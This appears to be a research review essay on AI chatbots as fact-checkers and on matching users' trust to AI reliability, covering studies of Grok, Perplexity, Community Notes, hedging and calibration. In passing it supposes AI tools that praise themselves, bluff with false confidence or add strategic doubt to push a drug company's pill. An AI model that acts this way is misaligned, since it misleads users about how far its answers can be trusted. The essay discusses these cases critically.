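On the social network X, users can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) collected about 1.67 million such requests in English between February and September 2025. The requests went to Grok, X's built-in chatbot, or to Perplexity, a rival.

People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Yet both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, so they did not simply favor their own users' side. Human fact-checkers and crowds showed the same pattern in earlier research.

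When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time. In 13.6 percent of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false, so at least one was wrong. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 percent of the time. That 64 percent is a more realistic benchmark for the chatbots than 100 percent, and part of their shortfall reflects hard or ambiguous posts.

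*@Grok Is This True?* also reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from the chatbots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When people knew which chatbot had written the check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. The party divide therefore seems to depend on what people think of the particular chatbot rather than being an automatic response to AI.

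*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes two chatbots with opposite political slants, both built on GPT-5.1. One had instructions to reflect left-wing principles and could search only left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian. The other had equivalent right-wing instructions and could search only right-leaning outlets such as Fox News. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, checked them with a chatbot, and rated them again.

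In the first experiment, each person used both chatbots:

| Headline | Change in trust after a correct verdict | Change after an incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93 | −0.96 |
| False | −0.78 | +0.45 |

Most people noticed the chatbot's slant, but it made little difference to how much they changed their minds. The main exception was true headlines that favoured the other party, where trust rose less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant. He and colleagues found no such effect for false headlines.

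In the second experiment, people chose their own chatbot, mostly along political lines: 89 percent of liberals chose the left-leaning one, and 64 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. So people may listen to a fact-checker from the other side when a researcher assigns it, but seldom choose one themselves. If people think an honest system leans the other way politically, they could reject it before reading its evidence.

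The table also shows that a wrong verdict reduced trust in true headlines as much as a correct verdict raised it. These chatbots were right about 80 to 91 percent of the time, partly because they were instructed to consult professional fact-checkers where possible. A less careful system would do more harm, and people's responses suggest they would not notice in time.

Polls fit the idea that Republicans and Democrats differ more over particular companies than over AI in general. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 39 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats trusted AI for information on politics and current events. But Axios (2026) reports that Republicans rated OpenAI's reputation 12 points higher than Democrats did, up from a gap of 1 point in 2024.

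X vouches for fact-checks without relying on a trusted authority. In its Community Notes programme, users write short notes on misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X displays a note only if users who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it's helpful. Since 2025, AI systems have been able to write notes too, and X labels these as AI-written.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI system that wrote fact-checking notes on posts for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all called a larger share of the AI notes helpful, though the advantage was smallest among right-leaning raters. In one version of their analysis, AI notes scored about 10 points higher out of 100 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 1 point higher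 among right-leaning ones.

This is encouraging for honest systems, because raters saw the AI label and could follow the notes' sources. But a note that raters find helpful may not be accurate. A rule that rewards agreement across parties may also create the incentive Morris described. A party's supporters may rate a true note unhelpful if it embarrasses their party, and a developer that wants more of its notes displayed will then learn to avoid the subject.

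### Early trust that outlasts its grounds

Forethought worries about *trust lock-in*, in which people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust and then find it hard to leave. People adopt tools they trust, and wide use makes a tool more trusted. Someone with an agenda could exploit this by building a slanted tool that looks neutral. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool will arrive first, and that commercial incentives will lead it to praise itself and criticize its rivals. Few users would check enough answers to notice that a rival was better.

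Some evidence suggests that a popular AI tool can displace other ways of checking claims. The news site Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that Community Notes lost contributors, notes and ratings in the three months after Grok's launch on X, compared with the trend before it. Renault and colleagues saw a similar drop but caution that they can't show Grok caused it. If it did, people moved from a system that requires agreement between opponents to one that a single company controls.

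Forethought's main remedy is open, auditable tools. Outsiders should be able to examine how a tool works and measure what it does, so that they have evidence to settle disputes over which tools deserve trust. This would weaken the incentive to build misleading tools. Forethought also suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which costs less than building their own.

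Finnveden argues that honest developers should start early rather than wait until such checks exist. Reputations take years to build, and whoever fills a niche first may gain a "semi-permanent advantage" over later competitors. Also, nobody yet knows what careful AI-based methods will conclude on many controversial questions, so people on both sides might agree now to give those methods some weight. Once the conclusions are known, the losing side will have a reason to call the methods unreliable.

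Forethought largely accepts this, despite its worry. Some tool will have the advantage of being first, and it would be a pity if the people most concerned about undeserved trust stayed out.

The argument for an early start seems sound, but the advantage could also weaken a developer's incentive to be honest. In Sobel's calculation, fear of losing listeners keeps a self-interested adviser truthful. If habit keeps nine out of ten users in place even after a proven lie, the developer loses only a tenth as much by lying, and the lie becomes worthwhile once it gains more than 0.9 instead of 9. A tool that earned users' trust early could therefore stop deserving it once those users were unlikely to leave. An audit trail would reveal the change, but it would restrain the developer only if users could easily leave, for instance by taking their saved work and settings to a competitor.

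## Expressing uncertainty and matching trust to reliability

A developer that hopes to win users early has a reason to make its system sound confident. Suppose two chatbots answer the same question about a tariff exemption, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right. One says the exemption applies. The other says it probably applies, but that the rules changed recently and it couldn't confirm the new ones. The second answer is more honest, but an importer may well prefer the first.

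Li and Aral found such a penalty in their experiment with AI search results. Some participants saw answers with statements marked green if they had support online and orange if they had conflicting evidence or none. On average, the marks lowered trust by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, while reference links raised it by 0.09.

Li and Aral report that trust fell with both versions, but participants trusted answers 0.34 points less with orange marks alone than with both colours. If the two versions appeared equally often, these figures imply that nearly all of the fall came from the answers with only orange marks. Showing where a system is sure may therefore offset most of the trust lost by showing where it is unsure.

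The fall in trust may have been justified, since people had good reason to doubt the orange statements. Li and Aral asked people to rate each answer as a whole, so we can't tell from the ratings whether they doubted the right parts.

### Trust that follows reliability

Engineers faced a similar problem with autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on why people rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Lee and See call this *misuse*. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them, which is *disuse*. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, where people use automation when it can do the task and not otherwise.

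Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so one can occur without the other. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to switch it on. They also distinguish several ways trust can match a system's abilities. Trust is well *calibrated* if its level matches how capable the system is. Calibration here describes the listener's trust, not the system's stated confidence. Trust has good *resolution* if it changes a lot when the system's capability does, and good *specificity* if it varies with the task and the moment.

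Good calibration is not enough, just as with weather forecasts. If a chatbot is right 70 percent of the time, a user who is 70 percent confident in every answer is well calibrated but still can't tell which answers to reject.

Discernment, the gap between how often people accept correct answers and wrong ones, measures what she is missing. Suppose users accept 80 percent of a chatbot's correct answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones, and its developer tries two different warnings:

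| Warning | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| One that lowers acceptance of everything | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| One that lowers acceptance of wrong answers only | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

A blanket warning doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and it does harm if most of the answers are right, while a targeted warning helps whatever the mix of right and wrong answers.

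### "I'm not sure, but"

Chatbots usually express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. All participants could search the web, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight questions right. In one group, half the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers randomly chose which answers to hedge.

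The first-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9 to 74.8 percent and raised the accuracy of participants' final answers from 63.9 to 72.8 percent. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. A separate, exploratory analysis allows a calculation of discernment:

| Answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
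| Group that saw no hedges | 89% | 67% | 22 points |
| First-person group, unhedged | 92% | 56% | 36 points |
| First-person group, hedged | 89% | 48% | 41 points |
| Impersonal group, unhedged | 95% | 67% | 28 points |
| Impersonal group, hedged | 83% | 52% | 31 points |

Random hedges probably helped because they prompted people to check, even though a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. In the first-person group, participants reported using their own web search for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of unhedged ones. People who search can find out that an answer is wrong, whatever led them to search. If participants had had no way to check, random hedges could not have helped them decide which answers to reject.

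Participants in the first-person group also accepted fewer unhedged wrong answers than people who saw no hedges. People may be more careful with all of a system's answers when it sometimes expresses uncertainty, though the difference could also be due to chance.

People who never saw the AI got 74.2 percent of their answers right, slightly more than any group that saw it. Nearly all of them searched the web, and an AI that is wrong half the time is a poor substitute for searching. The result would probably be different with a more accurate system.

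First-person hedges helped users most, but they also lowered participants' willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, although participants rated its trustworthiness about the same. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal in its answers". Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness to use it. As in the conspiracy experiments, a company that relied on user ratings would have chosen a worse version.

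### Doubt that never reaches the reader

Hedges can be more useful if they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers carry some information about which of its answers are correct, but users usually see only the text.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information gets lost. They showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with the models' ordinary explanations, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. They then compared these estimates with the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

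When one correct and one wrong answer were compared at random, the model's probability was higher for the correct one 75 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the model. People's estimates were higher for the correct one only 59 or 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. So the models' probabilities helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but their explanations mostly failed to convey that information. These are older models, and the gap may differ in current ones.

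Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. A developer could therefore raise its system's credibility just by making the explanations longer.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues worded explanations to express low, medium or high confidence, regardless of the probability the model assigned to its answer. They then looked only at cases where the wording matched that probability, to simulate a system that hedges when its probability is low. In those cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

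However, their own answers did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so when they recognised a doubtful answer, they had nothing better to replace it with. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who doubted an answer could search the web. Expressed uncertainty is most useful to someone who can check the answer, ask someone else or put off the decision.

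Some developers can't read a model's probabilities, so they need another way to estimate its certainty. *I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) presents CERTA, a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. CERTA measures how similar in meaning the question, the retrieved text and a draft answer are, then gives the model these scores and tells it to be honest about its certainty. The researchers tried it on 30 questions, each with a relevant, an incomplete and an irrelevant text. They report that CERTA helped identify uncertain answers, less often agreed too readily with users, and was more cautious about moral judgments.

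An answer can be similar to a source and still be false. "You can take clarithromycin with simvastatin" and "You cannot take clarithromycin with simvastatin" are about the same subject and differ by three letters, so both would probably score as similar to a page about the interaction. Similarity scores should therefore be more useful for detecting answers with no relevant source than answers that contradict their source. Di Scala and colleagues also tested only the system's output, so their results can't show whether readers would trust it more appropriately.

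### Explanations and labels that can mislead

Developers can also help users judge answers by showing supporting material. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI-written explanation of whether the fact was correct.

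The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, ranging from 81 to 86 percent. But this hides a large difference in how they treated wrong answers. If exactly 30 percent of the facts were wrong, the averages that Irons and colleagues report imply the following:

| Supporting material | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | Average time per correct judgment |
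|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 points | 46 seconds |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 65 points | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 98% | 59% | 39 points | 25 seconds |

The paragraphs saved time without reducing discernment. The explanations saved more time, but people who read them accepted most of the wrong answers. The researchers had told the model that wrote the explanations to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. A model told to argue both sides might do less harm. Even so, the participants thought a different AI was checking the answers, and many companies could easily offer this kind of "second opinion".

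The AI explanations also raised trust in the AI that had supplied the facts to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 when people had the full article.

Source labels can shift trust in an answer without indicating whether it is right. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) had 285 Americans rate personal finance advice. The researchers wrote three versions of each piece of advice, in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum, with the same facts, figures and recommendation. Some participants saw correct source labels, some saw wrong ones and some saw none.

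Correct labels made little difference. When advice in the AI style carried a wrong label, people rated both its overall quality and its fit to the person's situation 0.42 standard deviations higher than when it had no label. The advice was identical, so the label gave them no good reason to rate it higher.

Even without labels, people preferred the planner's writing style to the AI's on eight of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. But they thought the AI's style acknowledged risks about as well as the planner's. So admitting risk doesn't seem to be why the AI's advice was less appealing, and an honest system might be able to keep its caveats and still gain trust by writing more like a planner. A dishonest system might gain trust the same way. These were ratings of hypothetical advice, and people might choose differently with their own savings.

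### Does the penalty for doubt last?

If users can see how answers turn out, a system that bluffs should eventually lose their trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether this happens over repeated conversations. Participants answered questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

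When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, consistently helpful assistants persuaded them 67 percent of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21 percent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 percent for helpful assistants and 48 percent for unhelpful ones. Jones and colleagues treat the two kinds of assistant here as equally persuasive, so participants had learned nothing about the reliability of an assistant that was always wrong, even after four conversations with it.

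Trust also started high and fell when people saw evidence of errors. It did not rise when helpful assistants performed well. This suggests that an honest system may gain more when users discover its rivals' errors than when it gives good answers itself.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) show how quickly people can learn how reliable a system's stated confidence is. Their 200 participants saw a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots and its confidence as a percentage. They had to decide whether the AI was right, and learned the answer immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help participants decide.

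When that confidence roughly matched the AI's accuracy, participants accepted 72 percent of correct judgments and 48 percent of wrong ones in the first ten rounds. In the last ten of 50 rounds, they accepted 90 percent of correct judgments and 18 percent of wrong ones, so their discernment, the gap between the two rates, tripled from 24 to 72 points. People whose AI was consistently overconfident ended up with almost the same discernment, 73 points, because they learned to discount its claims.

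Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation. If the AI states confidence c, a person thinks it has a chance v of being right, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's basic trust in the AI, and w is how much attention they pay to its stated confidence. On average people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they gave the AI a 65 percent chance of being right when it claimed 50 percent confidence, and 89 percent when it claimed 90. After each result, b and w move in proportion to how surprising the result was, and w moves more when the stated confidence was further from 50 percent.

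In this model, a confident error reduces trust much more than a hesitant one. Suppose the learning rate, which sets how far one result moves b and w, is 0.1. If the AI claims 90 percent confidence and is wrong, the person's belief in its next 90 percent claim falls from 89 to 83 percent. If it had claimed only 50 percent and been wrong, that belief would hardly change. An honest system that hedges its doubtful answers therefore loses little credibility on its other answers when the doubtful ones are wrong.

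An earlier study, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) by Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, supports this. Participants saw an AI's stated confidence in each answer, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and immediately learned the result. After 10 ordinary questions, some of them saw five answers that were confidently wrong. Their average bet was then about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for those who saw no such answers, and it did not recover over the next 45 questions.

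Other participants saw five correct answers with very low stated confidence. This reduced their bets much less, but they went on to earn only 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents after the confident errors and 5.2 cents with neither. So a system that understates its confidence loses less trust than one that overstates it, but its users can end up almost as badly off.

Users therefore probably penalize a system less for admitting doubt when they soon see which answers were right. A more direct test would let people choose repeatedly between a system that bluffs and one that admits doubt, but none of these experiments did that. All of them also gave immediate and certain feedback. People who get advice about drug interactions often receive no such feedback, so a bluffing system could keep its advantage there indefinitely.

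A developer could supply some of the missing feedback by publishing an independently checked track record for each level of confidence. A user who learned that 95 percent of "I'm sure" answers were correct, but only 55 percent of "I'm not sure" answers, would know how much to trust each. Without such a record, users cannot tell whether an assistant's hedging reflects how reliable its answers are. Kim and colleagues warn that bad actors could add expressions of doubt to make false claims more persuasive. The drug company's assistant, for example, could express doubt about minor side effects and then recommend its owner's pill without hesitation.

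### One answer shown three ways

Suppose the importer asks a chatbot about her tariff exemption, and it tells her four things: that the exemption covers her goods, that she must apply before they arrive, that she must keep the invoices for five years, and that the exemption runs until the end of next year. The first three are correct, but the last is wrong because the government has moved the end date earlier. The chatbot is unsure of the end date because its sources disagree.

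The chatbot could present the answer bare, put "I'm not sure, but" before every statement, or put it only before the end date. Suppose that without hedges, readers accept each correct statement 80 percent of the time and the wrong one 70 percent, and that a hedge lowers acceptance of any statement by 20 points:

| Version | Correct statements accepted | Wrong statement accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
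| Bare | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Hedged throughout | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Hedged only on the end date | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

A chatbot that hedges every statement looks humble, but its hedges don't help readers tell which statements are wrong or learn which ones to trust.

Real systems will sometimes hedge the wrong statements. Suppose that over many such answers, the chatbot hedges 60 percent of its wrong statements and 20 percent of its correct ones. Readers would then accept 76 percent of correct statements and 58 percent of wrong ones, so discernment would be 18 points. The gain over the bare version is the effect of a hedge multiplied by the difference between the two hedging rates:

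20 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 8 points

A developer can increase this gain by making the hedge more noticeable or by placing it more accurately. A more noticeable hedge also makes people reject more of the correct statements that carry it, a problem that more accurate placement avoids.

The calculation leaves out what the importer does next. If every statement is hedged, she has four things to look up and may not check any of them. If only the end date is hedged, she can check it on the customs authority's website before risking the $3,000 penalty.
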